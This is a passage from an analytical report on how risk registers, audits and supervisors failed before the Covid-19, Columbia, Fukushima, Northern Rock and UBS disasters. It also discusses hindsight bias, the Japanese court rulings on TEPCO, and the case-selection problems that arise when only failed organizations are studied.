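The government's risk assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019 used "reasonable worst-case scenarios", each a single severe but plausible version of a danger. Whether an influenza scenario covered Covid-19 depends on which control is considered. Planners could have used it to work out how many hospital beds and protective gowns they would need in any severe respiratory epidemic, but not to prepare a treatment, because influenza drugs and vaccines don't work against a coronavirus. Whether an entry existed therefore has no single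 answer, which is a different problem for the classification from the one Silicon Valley Bank poses.

The part of the risk that influenza planning missed could have been absent from the assessments, scored too low or left unmitigated, depending on how those assessments treated other new diseases.

NHS Providers' *UK Covid-19 public inquiry module 1 report* (2024) summarizes the Inquiry's finding that the approach to risk assessment was flawed. That finding is compatible with all three, so it doesn't justify choosing one. It is a general verdict reached after the pandemic and can't replace the original scores.

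Another of the Inquiry's findings gives some support to the label "unmitigated". According to REHIS, a Scottish environmental health body, the Inquiry also found that Britain had failed to learn fully from past emergency exercises and outbreaks. The label fits if officials wrote down a lesson from an exercise and then did nothing about it, but not if they never drew the lesson.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended ending the "reliance on single reasonable worst-case scenarios" and assessing a wider range of them. That would help with a disease that planners had left out or imagined too narrowly, but it would do much less about lessons they had already recorded and not acted on.

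## What auditors and regulators had said before the disasters

British pandemic planners didn't fully learn from their own exercises, and organizations often don't fully learn from auditors' findings either. Auditors or supervisors were monitoring NASA, TEPCO, Northern Rock and UBS in the years before their disasters. Some missed the problem, some described it but didn't get an adequate response, and some gave reassurance that proved wrong.

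| Review | Result | What mainly decided it |
|---|---|---|
| NASA, 1988 audit of risk records | Named the problem | The auditors could only advise |
| NASA, 1990 congressional audit | Named the problem | NASA could decline to act |
| NASA, 1996 review of a new contract | Reassured | The review came too early to see the effects |
| NASA, 1999 independent assessment | Named the problem | Weak follow-up |
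| TEPCO, 2008 peer review and 2010 follow-up | Criticized, then reassured | The follow-up covered safety culture in general |
| TEPCO, 2008–2009 interim earthquake reports | Reassured | Tsunamis were outside their scope |
| Northern Rock, 2006 supervisory review | Missed the problem | The reviewers had no financial analysis |
| Northern Rock, 2007 questions about stress tests | Named part of the problem | The questions came late and without force |
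| UBS, internal audits | Missed the mortgage risk, but named weak controls | Weak follow-up |

### The warnings NASA received

After Challenger, the presidential commission asked for outside auditors to check NASA's review of its own risk records. The National Research Council did the audit and published it as *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988). Its committee met about once a month for over a year, visited NASA centres and contractors, and read their documents, which is more access than most outside auditors get.

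Each waiver for a part on the Critical Items List relied on a "retention rationale", a written case for keeping the part. The committee found that NASA used these rationales to justify the design "as is" and made little effort to find creative ways to eliminate the failures. It judged the waiver decisions subjective and the rationales biased towards proving the design safe. It also called for numerical measures of risk and for analysis of the shuttle as a whole. Thirteen years later, Paté-Cornell and Dillon were still arguing for whole-shuttle analysis.

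The audit had some effect. The committee sent NASA two interim reports with more than a dozen recommendations and suggestions, and some of its concerns had been resolved by the time the audit ended. But the committee also wrote that it was "favorably impressed" by NASA's work. It could only advise the agency's head, and could not block a waiver or return a few years later to count how many remained. Many waivers later went ten years without a review.

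Other reviewers examined who controlled NASA's safety staff. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the Challenger commission wanted a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created one in July 1986, but its head lacked that authority, and safety staff still depended on other programs for money. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that NASA "did not have an independent and effective safety organization". Safety offices at the field centres got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to oversee, so a safety manager would have to ask a program for the money to investigate its mistakes. The auditors recommended central funding, but NASA never adopted it.

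In 1999, after several close calls, NASA set up the Shuttle Independent Assessment Team. The team warned that the shuttle program was wrongly "using previous success as a justification for accepting increased risk". It also found flaws in the systems for tracking problems and waivers. Three years later, the manager of the shuttle's external tank used the same reasoning to defend flying even though the tank was shedding foam.

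NASA formed another team to act on these findings, but the advice the Columbia board quotes from that team is mostly about better communication. A rule would have been more useful, such as one requiring a physical test whenever managers relied on past flights to justify the next one.

In 2002, a task force studying how to contract out shuttle work went further, proposing that every launch need "three keys", one held by an independent safety body that could stop any launch by withholding its approval. To stop Columbia's launch, safety staff would also have had to recognize the danger from foam. The Columbia board found that they had repeatedly accepted critical risks without adequate analysis, and people who regarded foam as a repair problem would probably have approved the launch.

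None of the findings the board quotes from these reviews mentions foam. NASA could have accepted them all without changing its hazard report on debris, although a safety office with its own money and authority would have been better placed to challenge that report.

### How TEPCO and NASA got good marks

Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. In November 1996 the panel reviewed a contract that transferred much of NASA's responsibility for shuttle safety to a private company. It concluded that streamlining the program had not created "unacceptable flight or ground risks". But NASA was still phasing in the contract. The changes cut tens of thousands of mandatory government inspection points and weakened NASA's engineering expertise, and their effects took years to appear. The panel's conclusion may have been reasonable in 1996, but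 it needed checking again once the contract was fully in effect.

The World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members run nuclear plants, reviewed TEPCO in 2008 and said that aspects of its safety culture needed improvement. TEPCO responded in November 2009 with a document called "Seven Principles of Safety Culture". According to TEPCO, a follow-up review in 2010 found that the company had improved sufficiently.

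In October of that year, the nuclear division recorded a tsunami as a threat to its output and costs. TEPCO doesn't describe what the reviewers examined, so it's unclear whether they saw the division's risk tables. A company can respond to a comment about its culture by adopting new principles without changing any entry in its risk register. To check whether the principles had changed anything, a reviewer could have compared the entries for a few serious hazards from before and after the company adopted them.

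In September 2006 the regulator, NISA, ordered a recheck of earthquake safety that was closer to the actual danger, because it had to cover tsunamis. After an earthquake hit another TEPCO plant in 2007, the company decided to issue interim reports, partly to show the public early on that its plants were safe. It submitted one for Fukushima Daiichi's Unit 5 in March 2008 and one for the other five units in June 2009.

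The interim reports covered the reactor buildings and other main safety equipment. TEPCO announced it would deal with tsunami safety in the final report but set no public date for that report. NISA accepted the interim review in 2009. Someone who heard only that the plant had passed could easily have assumed the review included tsunamis.

TEPCO had some good reasons for the delay. NISA had issued further orders after the 2007 earthquake, and all the power companies needed the same specialists at once. But in December 2010 the company planned internally to submit the final report between the 2011 and 2015 financial years, which at the latest would have been more than nine years after the original order. NISA had the legal authority that NASA's advisers lacked, and could have asked for the tsunami section first.

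### Northern Rock's supervisors

In February 2006 an FSA panel reviewed Northern Rock and scheduled the next full review for three years later. Supervisors had proposed two years, according to Pollock's *FSA's many failings* (2008). Accountancy Age's *FSA bosses grilled over Northern Rock* reports that Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, later admitted that the longer interval was inadequate.

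But the shorter interval alone wouldn't have helped much, because it would have put the next review in February 2008, five months after the run. An earlier review would have needed a trigger, and The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008) says the FSA had none for reassessing how closely to watch the bank. Property Week, citing The Times, reports that Northern Rock breached capital rules six months before its collapse but remained under light supervision.

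The 2006 panel also lacked the information it needed. FSA procedures didn't require supervisors to provide developed financial analysis, so the panel's papers met the rules even though they didn't compare Northern Rock's funding with that of similar banks. The finance director's retirement was one of the few issues the review singled out for close supervision. The FSA's own record understated the bank's risk. Sants said in evidence, reported in MPA's *FSA admits Northern Rock lessons*, that the FSA had rated the bank's chance of getting into difficulty as low.

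Supervisors had little contact with Northern Rock that might have changed that rating. Moore (2008), in *The blame game*, counts eight supervisory meetings between January 2005 and 9 August 2007. Five took place on the same day and two were by telephone, so the meetings took place on at most four days. The average for the five largest retail banks was 43 meetings. Until February 2007, the teams responsible for Northern Rock worked mainly on insurance companies.

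The FSA was identifying problems with the bank's stress tests by July 2007, according to news agency reports reposted by EMAG, a campaign group for insurance policyholders. Sants told Parliament that the FSA should have pressed the bank harder and sooner. The funding market closed in August, so even a cooperative board would have had little time to replace billions of pounds of funding.

The FSA also probably wouldn't have asked for the right scenario. Its chairman, Sir Callum McCarthy, admitted that its stress tests hadn't included a general crisis in the credit markets, according to *FSA under fire over Northern Rock*. A supervisor's legal power to make a bank run another test does little good if the supervisor and the bank have both left out the same event.

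The authorities had neglected a different weakness they knew about. The National Audit Office's *HM Treasury the nationalisation of Northern Rock* says that in 2004 the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FSA identified gaps in their ability to deal with a failing bank. They did some work on them but didn't make it a priority. Closing the gaps might have made the rescue quicker, but it wouldn't have changed how Northern Rock funded its loans.

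### The FSA's audit of itself

Sants commissioned an internal audit of the FSA's supervision in October 2007, and the FSA published a summary on 26 March 2008. Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern* lists four main failings:

- Supervisors hadn't followed up rigorously with the bank's managers on the weakness of its business model.
- FSA managers hadn't adequately checked the supervisors' work.
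- Too few people were directly supervising the bank.
- The FSA hadn't made sure that supervisors used all the available information about risks.

The auditors compared the supervision of Northern Rock with that of five other firms and found it at the extreme end of the range. Staff had kept no formal records of key meetings, so the 2006 judgement was hard to challenge at the time, and the auditors couldn't establish later whether the analysis had been sound.

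The FSA's report was unusually frank for an internal audit. *UK Financial Services Authority Admits Failings Re Northern*, a US embassy cable published by Scoop, reports that some in the industry thought it went too far. However, the auditors endorsed the FSA's general approach to risk and mainly blamed the way staff had applied it. This seems too generous, since the FSA's own procedures had let the panel meet without serious financial analysis.

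The FSA's board said that better supervision wouldn't necessarily have changed the outcome at Northern Rock. That conclusion served the board's interests, but it is probably right about the last few months before the bank failed. It is less convincing about 2005 or 2006, when the bank still had time to change how it funded itself.

In response to the audit, the FSA promised a minimum number of supervisors for every large firm and a group of specialists to check their work regularly. The Treasury Committee's later report, *Banking Crisis*, said that the FSA had "failed dreadfully" but had begun to correct itself through this programme. The auditors were helped by the chief executive's backing and a public scandal, neither of which somebody raising the same points in 2006 would have had.

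### What UBS's auditors found

UBS's internal auditors examined its investment bank many times before the crisis. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, they never warned in those audits about the risks of subprime securities. They did repeatedly criticize the investment bank's infrastructure and how it approved transactions and new business.

The criticism of approvals was useful because a better process might have led UBS to cap its mortgage trades. A cap could have limited the bank's losses even if nobody there had realized how dangerous the securities were. However, the Commission doesn't attribute the write-downs to obvious errors in the bank's processes, and it says the slow repair of the infrastructure didn't cause them.

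The auditors also came close to identifying the main danger when they told the group risk committee how suddenly top-rated mortgage securities could lose their protection. Neither UBS nor the Commission found evidence that anyone followed up on the point, and the wider analysis the committee requested came too late. Formal findings are harder to lose track of than remarks in a meeting because they usually have an owner and a deadline for a reply.

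Swiss supervisors missed the danger too. International practice let banks use their own value-at-risk models to calculate their capital requirements, and UBS's models produced a very low requirement for its super senior holdings. A supervisor checking whether UBS had enough capital was therefore relying partly on the same mistaken risk estimate as the bank's managers. The Commission acknowledges that supervisors failed to recognize the risks in time, but its public summary, unlike the FSA's audit, doesn't examine the Commission's own supervision.

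The Commission learned much more once it asked specific questions. In early 2008 it required UBS to investigate itself using a detailed questionnaire, and the bank delivered its report on 4 April. Many of the report's facts, such as how little of each position the hedges covered, were in the bank's records before the crisis. The Commission could presumably have asked for them earlier, but it would have needed a reason to doubt the "fully hedged" label.

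### How much an audit can change

The auditors of 1988 had good access to NASA but no control over its waivers, and NISA and the FSA didn't use their legal authority to demand the missing scenario. Reviewers did follow up at TEPCO, but on a general comment about culture, and this didn't help much. To change an entry in a risk register, an audit probably needs access, legal authority and follow-up, as well as a finding specific enough that somebody can check whether the entry has changed. The four cases are consistent with this, but they can't prove it or show how often audits succeed, because an audit that prevented a disaster wouldn't be among them.

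NASA's own review after Challenger came closest to meeting those conditions. The National Research Council explains that from March 1986, managers had to resubmit every item in the two most serious classes for a new waiver. Engineers had to redesign any item that failed and requalify it for flight. With the fleet grounded, reviewers had a direct way to change both the list and the shuttle. Even then, the council's committee found that the written cases for keeping parts mostly defended the existing design.

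## Judging what was foreseeable after the outcome is known

Nearly everyone who has assessed these registers and audits already knew which disaster followed. People who know an outcome tend to judge it more foreseeable than they would have beforehand, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. A warning about foam or tsunamis may therefore seem clearer to investigators than it did to the managers who received it.

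### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect in experiments he published in a 1975 paper, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, along with four possible outcomes. One group read no ending. Each of four other groups read a different outcome presented as the true one, so three of the four read a false ending. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

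Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. False endings also raised estimates. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory a 38.4% chance on average, compared with 21.3% among those who read no ending.

Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, using four events. The estimate rose in every one, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The odds roughly doubled, so an outcome that would have seemed 20% likely would now seem about 33% likely. This multiple tended to be larger for outcomes that had seemed less likely, which matters for rare disasters.

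The endings also changed which facts students thought were important. One sentence in the passage said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who read that the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 out of 7, compared with 4.28 for students given no ending.

Asking people to ignore the outcome barely helped. When Fischhoff told another group to answer as if they didn't know what had happened, their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high. A further group guessed how students who hadn't been told any outcome would answer, and overestimated by 8.7 points.

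It is reasonable to revise an estimate somewhat after learning the outcome. Somebody who knows that the Gurkhas won two of four similar wars, and then hears that they won a fifth, can raise their estimate of the Gurkhas' chances from 50% to 60%. But this revision doesn't explain why people misjudge what they or others would have thought without the news.

Later studies mostly support the effect. A 2004 meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues pooled 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, usually considered small to moderate. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60. At that size, the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about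 73% of those who don't. The failures, from 2024 and 2025, are a reason not to use any of these figures as a standard correction. Investigators who spend a year on a disaster could also be more or less biased than students who read one paragraph.

### Two hundred warnings and one disaster

An inquiry starts with the accident and works backwards. Fischhoff compares this to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the places where someone coming from the entrance could get lost. He quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of the attack on Pearl Harbor, who wrote that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear". In Safari Books Online's *Hindsight bias*, he credits her with showing how people blamed the naval commander at Pearl Harbor for missing signals that had been "buried in noise".

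Suppose a company receives 200 serious-looking warnings in a decade, and one of them precedes a disaster that costs $2 billion. Fully responding to any one warning costs $20 million and would prevent the disaster it describes.

| Policy | Cost of responses | Loss from the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Act on none | $0 | $2 billion |
| Act on all 200 | $4 billion | $0 |
| Check all 200 for $200,000 each, then act on the ten best supported | $240 million | $0, if the right one is among the ten |

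If nothing distinguished the warnings at the time, each had a 1 in 200 chance of being the real one, and ignoring it carried an expected loss of $10 million, half the cost of responding. A manager who ignored the real one made a defensible choice, but investigators will probably read its file closely without opening the other 199.

The choice is much harder to defend if a cheap check would have put the warning among the ten most credible. Its chance of being real would then be 1 in 10 and the expected loss $200 million, ten times the cost of responding. An inquiry needs to find out what other warnings the manager had and whether anything made this one stand out. Even the figure of 1 in 200 comes from hindsight, since nobody could count the disasters until the decade was over.

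The answer also depends on the size of the loss. If the disaster would cost $10 billion, acting on all 200 warnings would be worthwhile even without a way to tell them apart.

### What the Fukushima courts decided

Japanese courts have repeatedly had to judge what TEPCO's executives could have foreseen. Each time, the main evidence was the government's 2002 earthquake evaluation and the 15.7-metre tsunami calculation that TEPCO received in 2008.

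| Date | Court and case | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Tokyo District Court, criminal trial | Acquitted three former executives |
| July 2022 | Tokyo District Court, shareholders' suit | Ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen |
| January 2023 | Tokyo High Court, criminal appeal | Upheld the acquittals |
| March 2025 | Supreme Court, final criminal appeal | Let the acquittals stand |
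| June 2025 | Tokyo High Court, shareholders' suit | Overturned the 2022 award |

Prosecutors declined to charge TEPCO executives, but a citizens' review committee twice voted for prosecution, according to *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?*, an article by the anti-nuclear group CNIC. Court-appointed lawyers then charged the executives with negligence over injuries at the plant and the deaths of 44 hospital patients after the evacuation.

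These lawyers argued that TEPCO should have shut the plant until its defences were ready, not that it could have finished a sea wall in time. The Supreme Court of Japan (2025) accepted the lower courts' view that the executives were guilty only if the warning had been strong enough to justify a shutdown, a drastic step for a company with a legal duty to supply electricity. It found nothing unreasonable in the lower courts' conclusion that the government's evaluation hadn't shown a "realistic possibility" of a wave higher than the site's 10-metre ground level.

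The law professor Masahide Maeda writes in *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定* (2025), a commentary on the final criminal ruling, that the disputed point in the shareholders' suit was almost the same as in the criminal trial. Both courts had to decide whether the evaluation and the calculation were reliable enough to make the wave foreseeable. But the measure at stake in the suit was tsunami defences rather than a shutdown, and a warning too weak to justify closing a power station can still justify watertight doors. The suit also had a lower standard of proof, so the 2019 acquittals and the 2022 award don't necessarily conflict.

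The award, about $97 billion according to Fortune (2022), covered decommissioning, compensation and decontamination. Losses this large can justify precautions against unlikely events. A project costing 50 billion yen, roughly as much as the breakwater TEPCO's engineers had sketched, would pay for itself if it removed a 0.4% chance of losing 13.3 trillion yen.

The 2025 ruling is harder to reconcile with the award, because the High Court was deciding the same suit. It found that the executives couldn't have foreseen the tsunami. According to the AP report *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (MarketBeat, 2025), the court did not regard the long-term predictions as "pressing data" that required immediate action. The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court, which had apparently not ruled by early December 2026.

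The High Court described some officials' doubts about the evaluation in its judgment, published by the Courts of Japan. Before the evaluation was released in 2002, the Cabinet Office questioned whether anyone should invest heavily in defences on such uncertain grounds, and had a caution added to the preface. In 2003 the headquarters that wrote the evaluation graded its confidence in the location and probability of these earthquakes as C, or "somewhat low", on a scale from A to D.

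These facts are good evidence against the claim that the executives knew a great wave was coming, but they do less to justify doing nothing in the meantime. A low grade meant that the estimate was unreliable, so the true danger could have been larger or smaller. The Cabinet Office objected to large investments, but some useful precautions were cheap.

The same judgment describes the papers that engineers showed Sakae Muto, the deputy chief nuclear officer, on 10 June 2008. They included a 2004 survey in which seismologists gave an average weight of 60% to the view that such earthquakes could happen anywhere along the trench, and 40% to the view that none would happen off Fukushima. But they also included a graph showing a yearly chance of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million that a wave would reach the 13-metre ground at Unit 6. Makoto Takao, one of the engineers, told Muto that the evaluation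 gave no clear grounds for its conclusion, but that the conclusion couldn't be ruled out scientifically and the regulator's reviewers would expect TEPCO to use the evaluation.

Residents' lawsuits have continued. An order for TEPCO to pay doesn't by itself show that anyone could have foreseen the wave, because Japanese law makes nuclear operators liable without proof of fault. A Supreme Court decision of 22 January 2026 made eight High Court damages rulings final, according to the Japanese science ministry's *今回御報告する訴訟の一覧* (2026). On 16 October the Sendai High Court ruled in another case, and Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026) reports that TEPCO again has to pay.

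Courts have mostly decided claims against the government by asking whether it could have prevented the accident. The Supreme Court rejected four of them in June 2022, by three votes to one according to JAIF, a nuclear industry association. In a later case summarized by Japan's Ministry of Justice (2024), the Tokyo High Court held that the state wasn't liable whether or not the tsunami was foreseeable, because an order to TEPCO wouldn't necessarily have prevented the accident. Kobe Shimbun's *原発賠償関西訴訟、国の責任またも認めず* (2026) reports that the Osaka District Court also cleared the state on 2 September 2026.

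These rulings can't show how much hindsight influenced the judges, because every judge knew about the disaster. The acquittals do show that courts don't always call a disaster foreseeable when they know it happened.

### Dekker's argument and the records that were wrong anyway

Safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues against judging decisions by their outcomes. In his view, people do what makes sense to them given their goals, their knowledge and the demands on their attention. An investigator who writes that people "should have noticed" something is describing what the investigator knows now, which doesn't explain why the decision seemed sensible then. Woods and colleagues, quoted in a commentary on Fischhoff's paper, similarly warn that knowing the outcome "trivializes the situation confronting the practitioners".

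Dekker's argument applies well to part of Muto's decision in July 2008. Experts disagreed about the danger, and if the earthquake had come 50 years later, the same decision to ask the civil engineers' society for a study might have looked like ordinary prudence.

Some decisions can be judged bad without knowing their outcome. UBS counted protection against the first 2% of losses as full protection, which would have been wrong even if house prices had kept rising. Before anyone knew Columbia was lost, Linda Ham at NASA had dismissed the argument for accepting foam strikes. Dekker's approach is still useful here, because someone has to find out why people accepted the bad reasoning.

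Justice Koichi Kusano identified a similar failure at TEPCO. He agreed with the acquittals, but wrote separately that the company had a duty to report the 2008 calculation promptly because the regulator had ordered it to recheck the plant's safety. TEPCO took more than two years and ten months to report the calculation, and did so on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

Kusano thought a prompt report might have led the government to order better defences. The reactors had to stop for inspection at least every 13 months and couldn't have restarted without meeting such an order, so they might have been shut down when the wave came. He acknowledged that the government might not have issued the order. Still, if he is right about the duty, TEPCO was breaching it well before the wave, and would have been even without one.

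### Using only earlier documents

A fair test compares a register with the standard the organization had set for itself, using only documents dated before the event. The date limit matters because memories change. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated the probabilities of possible events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Afterwards, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had occurred.

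TEPCO's records show how documents can correct memories. In February 2008, staff wrote in slides for a meeting of senior executives that the plant's design tsunami might have to rise from 5.5 metres to 7.7 metres or more. The executives later denied hearing this explanation. The High Court didn't believe them, because the meeting had discussed another part of the slides. The court also rejected an official's statement that the meeting had approved a plan, because the minutes recorded no instructions on the subject.

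A reader who knows the outcome will notice the earlier documents that fit it, so those documents alone aren't enough to judge what was foreseeable. Comparing them with a standard that existed before the disaster helps, because the reader doesn't have to guess how likely the disaster once seemed.

NASA clearly fails this test, because its managers accepted the foam risk without the understanding that NASA's own definition required. Silicon Valley Bank also fails, because it breached its own interest-rate risk limits for long periods. TEPCO is a closer case, because the papers of June 2008 contain evidence for both sides on whether the safety recheck had to cover a 15.7-metre tsunami. TEPCO's delay in reporting the calculation is easier to criticize than its failure to build a wall.

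Judged by the standards in place at the time, Northern Rock does better than its reputation suggests. Its board had approved 20 scenarios, and no rule required one in which every funding market closed for months. But an organization can meet its own standard simply because that standard was easy. A reviewer then needs an outside comparison, such as what similar organizations were doing on the same date.

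## What changes when organizations that survived are compared

Every register examined so far belonged to an organization that suffered a disaster. Northern Rock's scenarios left out a long closure of funding markets, but other banks may have left it out too and survived. Studying only disasters is a case-selection error, separate from hindsight bias. Even an investigator who judged each failed register fairly wouldn't know whether its faults were less common in organizations that survived.

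### A fault that almost everyone has

Suppose researchers examine the registers of 1,000 firms, 20 of which later failed. They find serious flaws in 90% of the failed firms' registers and 85% of the survivors'.

| | Failed | Survived | Total | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed register | 18 | 833 | 851 | 2.1% |
| Sound register | 2 | 147 | 149 | 1.3% |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 | 2.0% |

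About 98% of the firms with flawed registers survived. An inquiry into the 20 failures would leave out these survivors and report that nine in ten of the failed firms had flawed registers, so many readers would wrongly conclude that a flawed register ruins a firm.

The flaws might still matter, since firms that had them failed about 1.6 times as often as firms that didn't. However, that difference depends on a single firm. If the failed firms had flaws at the same rate as the survivors, about 17 of the 20 would have them instead of 18, and chance alone would produce 18 or more about 40% of the time.

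Now suppose only 30% of the survivors had flawed registers. Firms with flawed registers would then have failed about 20 times as often as the others. The inquiry would have found the same 18 flawed registers in both cases.

Investigators can work out how one accident happened without a comparison group. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board fired foam at a wing panel and broke it, and that result holds however many flights landed safely. But the test doesn't show how often a badly accepted risk ends in disaster. NASA had accepted the foam risk in 1992 and then landed shuttles safely for ten years.

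### Why Columbia seemed to lose more foam

Selection can also distort the evidence inside one organization's records. Five of the seven known losses of foam from the bipod ramp happened on Columbia, which flew only 28 of the 113 shuttle missions. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board debated whether NASA had missed an obvious trend, then noticed that Columbia had also been much easier to check for foam loss. Before the Challenger accident, only Columbia and Challenger carried the cameras that photographed the tank after it separated.

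| Orbiter | Flights | Flights with pictures of the ramp | Known losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia | 28 | 26 | 5 |
| Challenger | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Discovery | 30 | 14 | 0 |
| Atlantis | 26 | 14 | 1 |
| Endeavour | 19 | 12 | 0 |

If p is the chance that any one known loss falls on Columbia, the chance that at least five of seven do is:

21p⁵(1 − p)² + 7p⁶(1 − p) + p⁷

The result is about 1% if p is Columbia's share of all flights (28/113), and about 6% if p is its share of the flights with pictures (26/73).

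The board concluded that the pattern probably resulted from the uneven photography. That seems reasonable, although 6% is still fairly low and doesn't rule out a real difference between the orbiters.

NASA's headquarters safety office made a more serious selection error before STS-113, the flight before Columbia's last. It estimated a 99% chance that the ramp area would not lose foam. The calculation covered only the 61 flights since the last loss NASA knew about, so it left out three earlier losses. It also included the right-hand ramp, where no one had seen foam loss, and treated flights without pictures as flights without losses. At the board's 10% loss rate, the chance would have been about 90%.

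### Eleven financial firms in the same crisis

The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) compared eleven of the world's largest banks and securities firms, some of which had come through 2007 much better than others. The group's seven regulators came from five countries and included the supervisors of UBS and Northern Rock. The regulators sent the firms a long questionnaire and met with senior managers in November 2007.

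| Practice | Firms that did better | Firms that did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | Senior managers and business units discussed risks across the whole firm | Business units made some decisions about growth and hedging alone |
| Valuing complex securities | In-house experts assessed the underlying loans | Managers relied too passively on credit ratings |
| Managing cash and growth | Units paid for the emergency funding their business might need | Some funding plans rested on incomplete information |
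| Measuring risk | Managers used several measures and could change the assumptions quickly | Managers depended on particular measures with outdated assumptions |

Some of the better firms had identified major risks by the middle of 2006, which gave them up to a year to reduce or hedge those risks while doing so was still affordable. After the crisis began, the better firms were also more likely to check their valuations by selling a small part of a holding to see what price it fetched.

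The weaker firms' mistakes closely resemble those behind UBS's losses. They kept large super senior holdings, valued them at or near full price, and tended to assume that their prices would be as steady as those of top-rated corporate bonds. Some of the better firms looked at the gross size of their positions as well as the net size. The comparison therefore supports the view that UBS's way of scoring these securities was a real weakness that not every large bank shared.

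Most of the eleven firms used value at risk (VaR) as a main gauge of market risk, and most said it had performed as expected, so using it doesn't distinguish the firms that did badly. Those firms differed from the rest in having few other measures to compare it with.

The comparison also changes the lesson of Northern Rock. Many of the eleven firms were more vulnerable to a long market disruption than they had expected, and had to fund assets their emergency plans hadn't covered. All of them still found enough cash. So failing to plan for a long disruption was probably common, and Northern Rock's heavy dependence on wholesale markets was the more unusual fault. But these were global firms with many businesses, so they are an imperfect comparison for a British mortgage bank.

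The Senior Supervisors Group called its findings an "interim assessment". It based its judgments mainly on discussions with managers, and made them after everyone knew which firms had lost the most. The review covered events only through the end of 2007, well before the crisis peaked with the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008.

### Risk managers' rank at 72 American banking groups

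A larger study, *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012), does not rely on managers' explanations. It examined 72 listed American bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which together held 78% of the country's banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

The researchers used each company's public filings to build an index of how strong its risk management was. Four of the six items concerned the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with financial experience, and whether that committee met more often than average.

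They measured "tail risk" as the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. It averaged 4.7% from 1995 to 2010. A company whose index was one standard deviation higher, a typical distance from the average, had tail risk 5.4% to 13.2% lower the next year, depending on the statistical model. That would reduce a 4.7% fall to between about 4.1% and 4.4%.

The researchers also compared index scores from 2005 and 2006 with results in 2007 and 2008. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 10.6% lower tail risk during the crisis, and companies with higher scores had fewer bad loans and higher profits. Once the researchers adjusted more fully for company size, higher scores were no longer associated with smaller holdings of the riskier mortgage securities.

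Cautious banks may simply choose both safer business and stronger risk managers. Higher scores on the index still went with lower tail risk when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each company with itself in other years, which removes any difference in culture that stays constant. That comparison doesn't rule out the possibility that a bank became more cautious, and so cut its risks and promoted its risk officer at the same time. They concluded from further tests that such changes couldn't explain the whole result, but they acknowledge that the effect of risk management is very hard to separate from the effect of a bank's own caution.

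The sample also has a selection problem. The researchers chose companies by their size at the end of 2007, so banks that had failed or been taken over before then are missing from the earlier years.

Forcing every bank to copy the stronger ones might achieve less than these figures suggest. American law later required large banks to have risk committees and chief risk officers, and *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* points out that banks might comply but treat the requirement as a nuisance. A bank can also appoint a chief risk officer without giving that person influence. By 2008 all the companies in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer, but in 2009 fewer than half had one among their five best-paid executives.

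The study also shows that directors often lack relevant expertise, a fault that inquiries often criticize after disasters. In about 69% of the yearly observations, no independent director on the risk committee had experience in finance. An investigator who picked one of these companies at random would usually find that fault, whether or not the company was in trouble.

### Onagawa, Tokai No. 2 and TEPCO's other plant

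The 2011 tsunami hit several nuclear plants. The National Research Council gives these heights, which don't allow for the ground sinking during the earthquake.

| Plant | Operator | Tsunami | Main ground level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onagawa | Tohoku Electric | 13 m | 14.8 m |
| Fukushima Daiichi | TEPCO | 13 m | 10 m (Units 1–4), 13 m (Units 5–6) |
| Fukushima Daini | TEPCO | 9 m | 12 m |
| Tokai No. 2 | Japan Atomic Power | 5.4 m | 8 m |

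Onagawa was the closest of these plants to the earthquake's epicentre, and it faced a wave about as high as the one at Fukushima Daiichi. Its main buildings stood above the water, and all three reactors reached cold shutdown within half a day. The National Research Council credits the plant's good design against earthquakes and tsunamis.

The margin was small, though. Ground near the plant sank by more than a metre, leaving the site less than a metre above a 13-metre wave. Water still flooded some cooling pumps and knocked out two emergency generators, and only one of the plant's five outside power lines kept working.

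Tohoku Electric also had a more helpful historical record. Large tsunamis had already struck the coast near Onagawa, so the civil engineers' 2002 method gave a much higher wave estimate there than at Fukushima Daiichi. Building high was a good decision, but Onagawa's survival doesn't show that its operator was better at preparing for an earthquake missing from the record.

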